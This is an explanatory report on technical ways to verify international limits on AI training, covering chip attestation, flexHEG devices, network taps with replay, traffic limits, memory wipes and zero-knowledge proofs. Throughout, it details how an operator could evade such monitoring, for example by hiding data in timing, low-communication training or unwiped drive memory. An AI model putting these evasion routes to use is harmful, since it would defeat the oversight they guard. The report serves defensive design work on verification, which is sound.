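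Private Cloud Compute provides almost no evidence about training. Apple built it for inference, and its servers delete a user's data after each request, whereas a training run has to accumulate changes to the weights, often for weeks and across thousands of chips. The system also doesn't show what Apple's other computers are running. A phone won't send data to an unlisted server, but a server can train models in secret without receiving any requests from phones.

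### Whose signature is it?

Attestation could not cover every chip, because Nvidia's A100 and its predecessors lack the confidential computing mode. A verifier would have to check these older chips some other way or have the operator switch them off. This gap is shrinking, because recent chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. But newer chips have flaws too, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that manufacturers cannot patch flaws in a chip's circuits after making it.

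In 2025 and 2026, researchers with physical access to servers defeated protections of this kind. A cloud company can reduce the danger with locked cages and cameras, which help keep out thieves and rogue employees. Under a treaty, though, the operator would own the cages and cameras and could work on its own chips in private for months.

The certificates are a deeper problem. Gloria Z explains that whoever controls the manufacturer's signing keys could certify a nonexistent chip and produce a valid report for any software. Even outside tests tend to rely on the manufacturers. When CENSUS, a security company, examined attestation on H100 servers, it used checking services run by Intel and Nvidia, the makers of the processors under test.

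Apple has tried to reduce its dependence on any one manufacturer. In June 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's own security chip. For the components that could leak users' data, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers, along with a permanent record of all the hardware in this part of the system. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer. Relying on two manufacturers protects users if one is dishonest or careless, but all of these companies are American, so this would not reassure a Chinese inspector who suspected the American government of directing them.

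### Security hardware that both sides could inspect

One proposed remedy, called flexHEG, is to build the security hardware separately and let everybody examine it (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2024). Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, open-source processor that can see all data going in and out and block anything against the rules. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip.

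The rules would be software, so governments could change them as AI develops. Each update would need signatures from an agreed number of parties, for instance five out of seven. Chips would need an update perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. Foreign governments could then shut down a country's computers by withholding signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could always fall back on a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together.

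Rivals would still have to trust the people who design and make the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that commercial security chips are good enough, because manufacturers hurry to release products and design them for less dangerous opponents. Publishing the design helps, but an expert can still hide a subtle weakness in it. They therefore suggest that two blocs could design the device together, or each could supply its own processor, with the device locking if the two processors give different results. As an example, they say this duplication might increase overhead from 5% to 10%.

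Inspectors would also watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. Like random audits of computations, this sampling would probably expose an operator who had slipped in thousands of doctored devices, but it would almost certainly miss a single one. Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

FlexHEG is a design, and in 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected the research and development to take several years. They also described work on a prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned a three-part study, which begins with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*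 (2025), lists deployment by 2027 as a design goal, which looks optimistic given the earlier estimate.

Even if every AI chip made from January 2027 had the device, chips without it would still make up about 28% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2029, based on the earlier projections of the stock and assuming nobody retired them. A regime that started before 2030 would therefore need another way to check a large part of the stock.

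### At home and between rivals

A government that checks its own companies can fill many of the gaps in attestation with its ordinary legal powers, for instance by making chip manufacturers guard their signing keys. Few companies would attack their own hardware when an employee might report them. For inference on recent chips, existing attestation is probably good enough for these domestic checks, provided the government can also read the code. Covering a whole data centre would take more work. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes the current tools as a patchwork that needs further research and common standards.

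Between hostile states, how far a signature can be trusted depends on who made the chip and who is checking it. An American verifier might believe the certificate of an Nvidia chip in China, though the operator could still have tampered with the chip. The same verifier would have little reason to believe a certificate from Huawei, which answers to the Chinese government. A Chinese verifier would be worse off, because nearly every chip in an American data centre has a certificate from a company that the American government could order to lie.

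## Could outside devices check the work without trusting the chips?

A verifier that distrusts a chip's signature can monitor the data centre's cables instead. Almost anything a data centre computes is useless to its owner until the result leaves the building, and results normally leave through optical fibres that both sides can find and tap. Cankaya's 2026 design for MIRI uses the taps and hashes described earlier, and computers in an isolated room rerun a random sample of the work to check whether approved programs give the same results. Many of the parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system and tested it against attacks. The design does not cover secret data centres, as Cankaya acknowledged to a commenter on the forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

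### One request, from cable to verdict

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's notes to an approved model and asks for a summary. The model runs on a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips whose only connection to the outside passes through a network tap.

1. The request comes in through the tap, and the answer goes back out through it a word or so at a time. Logins, file transfers and other customers' messages share the same cable.
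2. The tap divides this stream into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. It does not interpret the data or look for where one message ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier along a fibre that a splitter divides in two, so the operator receives an identical copy. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap sends no timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide data in their last digits.
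4. The operator stores the plain traffic and writes a manifest, an index stating, for example, which hashes belong to the answer to which request.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into an isolated room inside the operator's data centre. The operator has to supply the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to rerun the computation.
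6. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, reassemble the request and the answer, and run the model again. They also check that the model is on the approved list and that the work was inference.
7. If the computers agree, a result in a format that both sides have settled in advance leaves through another split fibre. When all is well, it need contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious records. The patient's notes are meant to stay in the room either way.

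Requests normally arrive encrypted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the tap just behind the point where the operator decrypts them, or having the operator keep the keys so that the computers in the room can decrypt the traffic later.

Network taps are an established technology. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp trading traffic, and telecoms companies use taps for lawful interception. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap can be simple enough for people to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and the complicated checks happen elsewhere.

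An operator could compute something forbidden inside the pod, but the taps make it hard to get the result out, because stolen weights or an unapproved model's answers would appear in traffic that the operator could not explain. Very short messages might still go undetected, and the scheme also needs guards and sensors to make sure that nothing leaves by radio or through the power lines.

Training is harder to cover because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve users. The verifier must either draw its perimeter around the whole training cluster or tap the much faster cables inside it. Amodo Design is studying whether passive splitters work at those cables' speeds.

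### Why each side brings its own machines

Scher and Thiergart of MIRI expected replay to need a data centre that both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Cankaya is even more pessimistic about shared trust in chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

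His solution is to let each side use machines it trusts and compare the results. At the tap, for example, the verifier supplies the device that computes the hashes. The operator can check every hash, but a rigged device could send correct hashes and still hide a message in their timing or in the brightness of the light. So the operator adds its own device, which receives each signal and generates a new one at a time the verifier's device does not control. The operator's device could change the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's device to compare with the hashes it sent.

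Both sides have to trust only optical parts that contain no electronics. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Packets also contain fields that may hold almost any number, where an operator could hide data. The tap would overwrite these fields with random numbers, but whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, both sides therefore commit to a number before either reveals theirs, and the device combines the two numbers bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random.

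The isolated room would contain at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would use different chips and software, since comparing their results would not reveal a flaw they all shared. Each cluster would receive the same data, and no result would leave the room unless they all agreed. If the verifier's cluster put a stolen secret into its report, or the operator's cluster concealed a violation, its result would not match the others.

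A country may not be able to make chips that are fast enough to rerun a large model. A Chinese verifier, for instance, might have to use Nvidia GPUs that it suspects were rigged to help the other side. A small computer that the verifier does trust would then give the GPU the recorded input but withhold the recorded answer. Without that answer to copy, the GPU could produce a match only by doing the computation.

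### How many false records would escape?

The detection odds given earlier for random audits come from a simple formula. If the verifier replays a share *p* of all records and recognises every false one it replays, the probability that *k* false records all escape is

(1 − *p*)^*k*

A replay server with 1% of the data centre's computing power can check 0.1% of the work, the same rate as in the earlier example, if replay takes ten times as much computing as the original work, perhaps because the server has to run software written for another chip. The operator could expect to get about 1,000 false records through before the verifier caught one. The chance of catching at least one reaches 50% at about 690 false records and 99% at about 4,600.

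Whether 4,600 records is a lot depends on how much work each one contains. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) cites an average request of 5,400 tokens (words or parts of words) and an average answer of 600. For a model that uses 100 billion of its weights on each token, one request and its answer take about 1.2 × 10^15 operations. So 4,600 records of that size would contain about 5.5 × 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^24 threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. But if a record could be any size, an operator could fit a whole training run into a few hundred of them. The rules would therefore have to cap record size, or the verifier would have to sample by computing time instead of by number of records.

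A verifier can also start from the number of checks. If a share *f* of the records is false, *n* checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, however many records there are in total. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 GPUs that handle about 17 billion requests a day. This is what a day without a failed check would rule out, with 95% confidence:

| Requests checked that day | Rules out a false share above | False requests that could still escape |
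|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 500 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 51 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million |
| 17 million (0.1% of all) | 0.00002% | 3,000 |

Even the smaller numbers of checks would expose a long training run. The data centre in the earlier example hides 1% of its capacity and reaches 10^24 operations in about 116 days. If the operator disguised this work as ordinary requests of equal size, about 460 checks over the whole period, or four a day, would have a 99% chance of detecting it. But a covert influence campaign might need only a few thousand answers, and 10,000 checks a day would almost certainly miss it.

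Replaying a modest sample of requests takes little computing power. Cankaya estimates that the raw arithmetic for replaying 3,200 average requests a day would need about three ordinary server processors. He thinks the real number is at least ten times higher, because the processors have to reproduce how a GPU adds numbers.

These calculations apply only to work that appears in the records. Inspectors could find unrecorded work only by accounting for the site's total capacity, which Baker and colleagues suggest estimating from sensors such as power meters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including when training is hidden within declared inference. Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could make workloads hard to tell apart by their power use, so such signals may be weak evidence against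 a government.

### Why identical runs can differ

Replay works best if the same computation always gives the same answer, and on GPUs it often seems not to. The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010.

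A GPU adds up millions of numbers in parallel, and its software chooses the order partly according to the batch size, the number of requests it is processing together. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the system is busy. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this in software that turns text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions were identical, but changing the batch size shifted the results by up to about one part in ten million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in ten thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. In a chatbot, a shift that small can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely to come next, and the rest of the answer may then be different.

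A verifier could allow for small differences. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the verifier runs the approved model on the recorded request and answer and scores how far the answer departs from what the model should have produced. The verifier then judges whether harmless rounding could explain the score or whether the operator probably used another model, a cruder number format or different settings. Chatbots usually pick words partly at random, so the operator must also record the seed, the starting number for the random choices.

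Any tolerance lets a dishonest operator hide some information in the differences that the verifier accepts. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to measure how much. The better an approved computation predicts each word of the output, the less unexplained information the word can carry. A word carries none if replay predicts it with certainty, and about one bit if replay gives it a probability of one half.

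Alternatively, developers can make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Reports of how much this slows the GPU vary widely. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20% of throughput for the method that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published in 2025. Some people quote 5% for the same company's training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its V4 model. An operator that loses 20% of its throughput needs 25% more chips to serve the same users, while one that loses 5% needs about 5% more.

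Cankaya would avoid the cost by recording the conditions of each run instead of fixing them. The operator would note the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size, a single number, normally changes from moment to moment. In his tests, repeated runs of most models under the same conditions matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions, including one large model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, used a kind of addition in which parts of the chip add their numbers in whatever order they finish.

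He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia GPU round numbers. In one test on a block of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. A verifier with such a program would not need the operator's type of chip. But Cankaya has not yet shown that the program works for training or for chips from other makers, and he built it for a simpler kind of model than most of the largest ones.

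Rounding errors can help the verifier. If an operator secretly adds its own work to a batch, the batch size changes, and the errors in the honest users' answers may change with it. Software that gives the same answer at every batch size removes this clue. Treaty drafters might therefore prefer ordinary software with good records to perfectly repeatable software.

Developers could also switch to whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) gets identical results on a CPU and a GPU this way. Its speed tests compare the method only with the project's own slow version, so they do not show how much speed a company that already runs fast GPU software would lose by switching.

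### Whose machine should run the replay?

If replay happens on the verifier's hardware, the verifier can be sure which program produced the matching answer and can check it against the approved list. But a machine built by the other side then holds the operator's code, weights and customers' messages. Even a slow leak could reveal a training method. Cankaya says there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the verifier from the room where replay happens, and that even a few bits could matter.

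If replay happens on the operator's hardware, no secrets have to reach a machine the operator distrusts. The verifier can check that the committed input went in, that the committed output came out and how much computing this took, but not what the program did in between. An unapproved model will reproduce its own answers perfectly, and a training step can be as repeatable as an inference step. The operator could load weights with an approved hash and then run a program that ignores them. It might even store the recorded answers and have the machine read them back, unless the verifier could confirm that the memory was empty beforehand.

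Cankaya's room uses hardware from both sides, so the verifier gets the stronger evidence, while the operator relies on isolation and the comparison of results to protect its secrets. He would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical enough. A domestic regulator could use a simpler version with only its own replay machines, though companies would still want protection against leaks.

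Companies would much more readily accept replay on the operator's hardware. The verifier would then have to use the sizes of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computing to rule out forbidden work, without knowing what the program was.

### Pilots and cost

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots now under way. Amodo is combining network taps with the *DiFR* test on a rack of H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The paper reports no results from either pilot, so the evidence for replay still comes mainly from tests of its parts.

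The tap is further from ready. In simulation, the one designed by Cankaya and colleagues processed 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have rewritten packets at that speed using a reprogrammed network switch, but Cankaya wants simpler circuits with no software to hack, and he knows of nobody who has built the packet-rewriting part that way. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that operators could probably get around both taps and on-chip checks until research had made substantial progress.

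Cankaya aims for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, based on what he thinks companies and governments would accept. At New Carlisle, the $35 billion data centre, 1% would be $350 million and 10% would be $3.5 billion. A replay server with 1% of the site's computing power might use up the smaller budget, leaving nothing for taps. The target also excludes lost throughput, which could cost more than all the equipment if forcing exact repeatability reduced it by 20%.

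Storage should be less of a problem. Cankaya and colleagues assume in their worst case that each token leaves in its own message with about 200 bytes of packaging. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would then generate about 7 petabytes a day. They still expect storing the records to take up a negligible part of a data centre's budget. They think a small team of engineers could build a working demonstration in a few months.

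### Fault or fraud?

Some checks will fail even if nobody cheats. If the operator cannot produce a record that matches its hash, Cankaya would count this as an outright failure, which gives the operator a strong reason to keep backups. A record that matches its hash but does not replay correctly is harder to judge, because the operator may have lied about the model or the batch size, or a chip may have made a mistake. If the three clusters in the room disagree, the inspection equipment may be at fault, and no result leaves the room until someone has investigated.

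Repeating the replay should eliminate passing errors in the inspection equipment. But if the original computation contained an error, its record will fail every time, just as a false one would, so an operator can blame the hardware for a failed check with some plausibility. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, based on the rate Meta reported for training its Llama 3 model.

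More checking also produces more false alarms. Suppose one honest record in a million fails to replay. A verifier who checks 3,000 records a day would have a false alarm about once a year, but one who checks 17 million would have about 17 every day. An operator who slipped in 1,000 false records a day would add, on average, one more alarm. Nobody would notice it, because the daily count would already vary by about four. After a year the excess might stand out, but only if both sides knew the honest error rate precisely.

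The verifier can abuse faults too. Its cluster could disagree on purpose to block a report, and choosing whether to disagree would pass one bit of information out of the room. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate. Too high a limit would give both sides room to cheat, while too low a limit would mean honest errors keep triggering investigations.

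## Could secret training be ruled out without anyone reading the code?

The verifier gets its best evidence by replaying the operator's work on a machine the verifier trusts, but that machine then holds the operator's code and weights. Four other methods would reveal far less. An operator could limit traffic between its racks of chips, regularly wipe the chips' memory, show that every answer comes from a small input and a modest amount of computing, or supply zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With today's training methods, combining some of these could probably make it impractical to train a new frontier model secretly in a declared data centre. Smaller training runs would be much harder to stop. The evidence for all four methods so far consists of calculations and small experiments.

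### Slowing the traffic between racks

After each training step, which might take ten seconds, chips that train a model together have to combine their results into an update to its weights. The update is about as large as the model itself, so for a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, it is a terabyte. A user's question and the model's answer usually total a few kilobytes. A limit on how fast data can enter and leave each rack could therefore slow training while hardly affecting users.

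Racks in an AI data centre usually have a very fast network between them and a slower one for users' requests. The AI Futures Project proposes removing the fast one. That alone might achieve little, because by one rough estimate the slower network can still carry about a terabyte a second per rack. Each rack would also need a limiter, which would show the verifier how much data passes but not what it contains.

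MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* traces the idea of limiting traffic between groups of chips to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for small groups of tightly connected chips that nobody could easily network with other chips. MIRI's experiments aim to confirm the theory on real AI chips. A traffic limit still works if the operator knows all about it, whereas the power measurements described earlier are easier to fool. In one 2026 demonstration, an AI model wrote a program that trained a small neural network while its power draw traced the outline of a reclining man.

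Proposals differ a lot on how strict the limit should be. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026) calculates from the amount of text Google's models process that an average rack needs about 20 kilobytes a second, and suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes. This leaves no room for video or for AI agents that look at a screen. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* would allow 125 megabytes a second, because users who send many images might need 30 to 60 megabytes.

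A limit of 10 megabytes a second would fall between these two proposals. At that rate, sending one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training needs an update about every ten seconds, so training at that rate would be about 10,000 times slower.

The main weakness is low-communication training, in which each rack trains its own copy of the model and the racks only occasionally combine their changes, in compressed form. Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained this way using 20 copies, which were combined every 30 steps with each update compressed 146-fold. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model, a rack would compute for five minutes and then send 27 gigabytes, which takes about 46 minutes at 10 megabytes a second. Training would be about ten times slower than normal, instead of 10,000 times.

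The same arithmetic gives very different results for the other limits:

| Limit per rack | Time to send one full update | Slowdown of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| None (fast link, 400 GB/s) | 2.5 seconds | None |
| 125 MB/s, from Lucid Computing | 2.2 hours | 1.7-fold |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 10-fold |
| 100 KB/s, from Clymer | 116 days | 900-fold |

The last column is very rough. A frontier data centre would need to combine thousands of copies, not 20, and nobody has shown that training works as well with that many. Covenant-72B's developers also did not compare it with the same model trained normally. Low-communication training did match ordinary training in a controlled comparison, but the model had only 2 billion parameters.

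A tenfold slowdown is not enough, because the declared chips could still do as much secret training as a tenth of them could without the limit, which is far more than any plausible number of hidden chips could do. Slowing the declared chips by much more than 1,000-fold would add little benefit even if only 0.1% of the world's chips were hidden, because the hidden chips could then do more secret training than the declared ones. Only the strictest of the three limits comes close to a 1,000-fold slowdown.

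Lucid's looser limit is meant only to stop anyone from training a model much larger than today's. Each rack would have just enough memory to serve a current frontier model, which Lucid assumes has about 6 trillion parameters. Training a single copy of a model ten times larger would take the memory of at least 16 racks, which would have to exchange data throughout every training step. Operators would also have to send all incoming messages through a router that picks a rack at random, so that one rack could not reliably pass its results to another.

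Lucid Computing estimates that a secret training run would need at least 350 times the usual number of chips or amount of time. It used Anthropic's Claude to produce the estimates, and it has not yet built the system or had anyone attack it. The estimate falls to about 140 times if the operator can both compress the data passing between racks much further than anyone has shown to work at this scale and build the model with unusually narrow layers. It falls to as little as 25 times if the operator can choose which racks share a router. Lucid would therefore have auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them periodically.

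The design is not meant to stop anyone from training a model that fits in one rack, or adjusting an existing one. It would also require some rebuilding, because racks could do nothing except answer requests. Web searches, for example, would have to run on a server outside the rack, which would send the results back as a new request. In return, inspectors would not need to see any weights or unencrypted messages, and operators could use network equipment already on the market.

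### Training that looks like inference

Traffic limits work because training normally needs much more communication than inference. Reinforcement learning is an exception. The model generates many trial answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating answers, which a data centre can still do under tight traffic limits.

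For this reason, Clymer concluded after about a week of study that current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective. He considers an operator who has hidden 5% of its chips. The declared data centres could generate the trial answers while the hidden chips calculated the updates. Several studies suggest that most trial answers improve a model very little, so only the best few per cent would have to reach the hidden chips. Five per cent of China's AI computing power is about 0.5% of the world's, which is well within the AI Futures Project's estimate of what China could hide.

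The operator would have to get each new version of its secret model into the declared racks. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a 3-gigabyte part of a model would take about eight hours to load, a delay that Clymer thinks reinforcement learning could tolerate. The operator would also have to get the secret model's answers out, and these would not match the approved model's output. But the prototypes Clymer looked at accept mismatches in about 1% of output as ordinary rounding error, and he thinks that might be enough to get the answers out.

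According to Clymer, a regime would need to reach at least one of these thresholds to slow training substantially:

| Measure | Threshold | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for the servers' computing or memory | More than 95% used for approved work | No robust demonstration |
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for one wipe, without disks |
| Replay | Less than 0.01% of output unexplained | About 1% |

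For the first measure, the verifier would replay a sample of requests, work out how much computing or memory all the declared requests needed, and compare this with the servers' capacity. Arithmetic is hard to account for, because a chip that generates answers often uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity and spends the rest of the time fetching data from memory. The operator would have to fill the unused capacity with dummy calculations, which would use more electricity and might slow the servers down. Memory is probably easier to account for.

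The replay threshold may be achievable if Cankaya's bit-exact method works at full scale. In a later note, Clymer was more optimistic. He now thinks engineers could develop these measures at short notice, and that accurate replay and accounting for memory are probably workable.

He also questions how long any such measure would stay effective. He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that get around one, unless powerful AI speeds up their research. He sees no fundamental reason why training must involve more communication than inference. A company could also do research without any large training run, for example by training thousands of small models, one per rack, and sending out only the results of each experiment. A few kilobytes of results would pass through any of the limits above, and the company might learn from them how to build a better large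 model later.

### Wiping the memory

A secret training run has to store its progress somewhere. If every rack regularly erased its memory and then reloaded only approved weights, the operator would have to send the secret model back in after each erasure, within the traffic limit.

The verifier can confirm a memory wipe without trusting the chips. It sends a short random seed, and the operator's machines use it to calculate enough numbers to fill all of their memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows perhaps a thousandth of a second for each answer. A machine that kept something else in its memory would be missing some of the numbers and could not recalculate them in time.

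For this to work, the numbers have to be slow to recalculate. Each one is a hash of several earlier ones:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

where *L*(*n*) is the number stored at location *n*, *H* is a hash function, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the locations on which it depends. To replace one missing number, a cheater would first have to rebuild a long chain of others. In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, an ordinary server processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes in a thousandth of a second, so the engineers arranged the numbers so that replacing any one of them took at least 65,536.

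Amodo first wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, along with an attached drive. It then measured speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 GPUs and scaled them up to Nvidia's newer GB200. It estimated that wiping a GB200 tray, one of the drawers of processors in a rack, would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

Filling the disks as well would take about 24 hours, an estimate based on a single slow drive. The manufacturer advertised 4,000 megabytes a second, but the drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte. Amodo scaled that time up to the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system. Writing to several drives at once, or using faster ones, could shorten it considerably. The engineers have already corrected the post once, because their first calculation left out part of the security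 requirement.

It is also unclear how much data would survive a wipe. Amodo expects a minimal operating system to keep the unwiped part below one gigabyte. But drives also contain spare memory that the computer normally cannot reach, and an operator might be able to use it by rewriting a drive's internal software. On one reading of Amodo's figures, this would leave about 110 terabytes per rack unwiped, enough for 110 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Even one gigabyte might be too much, since Clymer calculates that destroying a 1-gigabyte model would require erasing more than 99.99% of a rack's memory.

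The simplest remedy would be to keep all disks outside the racks, which Amodo Design lists among the questions for further work. Inspectors would also have to wipe every device at the same time, including network switches, which have memory too. Otherwise the operator could move data from one device to another. In the summer of 2026, Amodo still described memory wipes as work in progress.

A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of a data centre's working time. A rack limited to 10 megabytes a second can receive at most 864 gigabytes in a day, too little to reload a secret one-terabyte model before the next wipe. Compression weakens this safeguard. Researchers have reduced model weights 16-fold with little loss, and a model compressed that much would load in under two hours. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the compressed model would still take a week to load.

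Clymer asks for wipes every few minutes because smaller models load faster. Under his traffic limit, a rack could receive only about 6 megabytes in one minute. He knows of nobody who has split a model close to the frontier into independent parts that small, and he is not sure it is possible. But at current speeds, nobody could wipe a rack every few minutes. For now, daily wipes combined with a strict traffic limit would make it much harder to secretly train large models, but only slightly harder to secretly train small ones.

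This method exposes almost nothing, because the verifier sees only random-looking numbers that it could have calculated itself. When the operator reloads the approved weights, the verifier can check their hash.

### Limits on each answer

The previous two methods restrict a whole rack. Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose restricting each piece of work instead. They argue that inference divides naturally into small, separate tasks but frontier training cannot be divided this way.

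Suppose an operator freezes a program *P*, which includes the model's weights, and gives the verifier its hash. The data centre's work is compartmentalised if everything it sends out can be divided into outputs *y*, each with its own input *x*, such that

*y* = *P*(*x*), size of *x* ≤ *a*, size of *y* ≤ *b*, computing used ≤ *c*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are agreed limits. In other words, anyone with the frozen program could reproduce any output from a small input and a modest amount of computing. Nothing that the data centre worked out in the meantime, such as changes to the weights, may affect the result.

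The verifier would pick outputs at random and have the operator reproduce them on a replay machine that the operator owns. No secrets would reach a machine that the operator distrusts, but the verifier has to know that nobody stored the answers, or extra weights, on the replay machine beforehand. Wiping its memory could establish this, and is far more practical for one small machine than for an entire data centre.

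One of the paper's authors says that any large training run would exceed the limits by a factor of a million or more. This is true for frontier models. A very long request, of a million tokens, contains about 2 megabytes of input. Training on a trillion tokens, a thirtieth to a hundredth of what developers now use, would take about 2 terabytes, a million times as much. It would also take about three million times as much computation, since training on a token needs roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it.

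An operator might try to split the training into steps no larger than an ordinary request. But each step would have to start from the weights left by the previous step, along with other numbers that the training software keeps for each weight. For Kimi K3, a large open model, these come to 10 to 20 terabytes. All of it would count as input, because it is not part of the frozen program.

The margin is much smaller for other kinds of training. It also depends on what the regime wants to allow, since users who send long videos would need a higher limit:

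| Secret work | Input needed | Compared with a 2 MB limit | Compared with a 2 GB limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a trillion tokens in one piece | 2 TB | 1 million times | 1,000 times |
| One training step for Kimi K3 | 10–20 TB | 5–10 million times | 5,000–10,000 times |
| One training step for a billion-parameter model | 16 GB | 8,000 times | 8 times |
| One training step for a 100 MB add-on to an approved model | 100 MB | 50 times | Within the limit |

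The add-on in the last row represents a common way of adapting a finished model, in which developers train a small set of extra weights and leave the original ones unchanged. Compression would shrink all these margins further. With a 2-megabyte limit, a hundredfold compression would hardly matter for Kimi K3 but would bring the add-on within the limit. The factor of a million therefore applies to training large models from scratch with inputs the size of long documents, not to training in general.

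The regime would also have to control how often an operator may freeze a new program, because each new version brings in up to several terabytes of weights at once. If an operator could freeze a new version every hour without anyone asking where the weights came from, it could train in hidden data centres, bring in each improved model as a new version, and use the declared data centres to generate trial answers for training the next one, all of which would pass the test. Requiring new weights to go through the approved list first would prevent this, but the review would cause delays.

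Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their tests during a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to defeat them. Their claim is much bolder than that of Clymer, who expects that better algorithms might learn from very small messages. Both may be right if developers find a way to build capable models from thousands of small ones, because this would no longer be a frontier training run in the usual sense. So far, the proposal consists only of an argument and protocols, and a regime would need evidence from real data centres before relying on it.

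### Proving the work in zero knowledge

With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could show that an approved model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights to anyone, even to an isolated machine. The operator commits to the weights, runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights, applied to this input, give this output. The verifier checks the proof with a short calculation.

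A trick for multiplying large tables of numbers, the main work of an AI model, gives an idea of how such a short check is possible. Suppose the operator claims that tables *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns, multiply to give *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way would take a trillion small multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether

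*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

which takes only 300 million. If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Cryptography then makes it possible to perform checks like this on hidden numbers.

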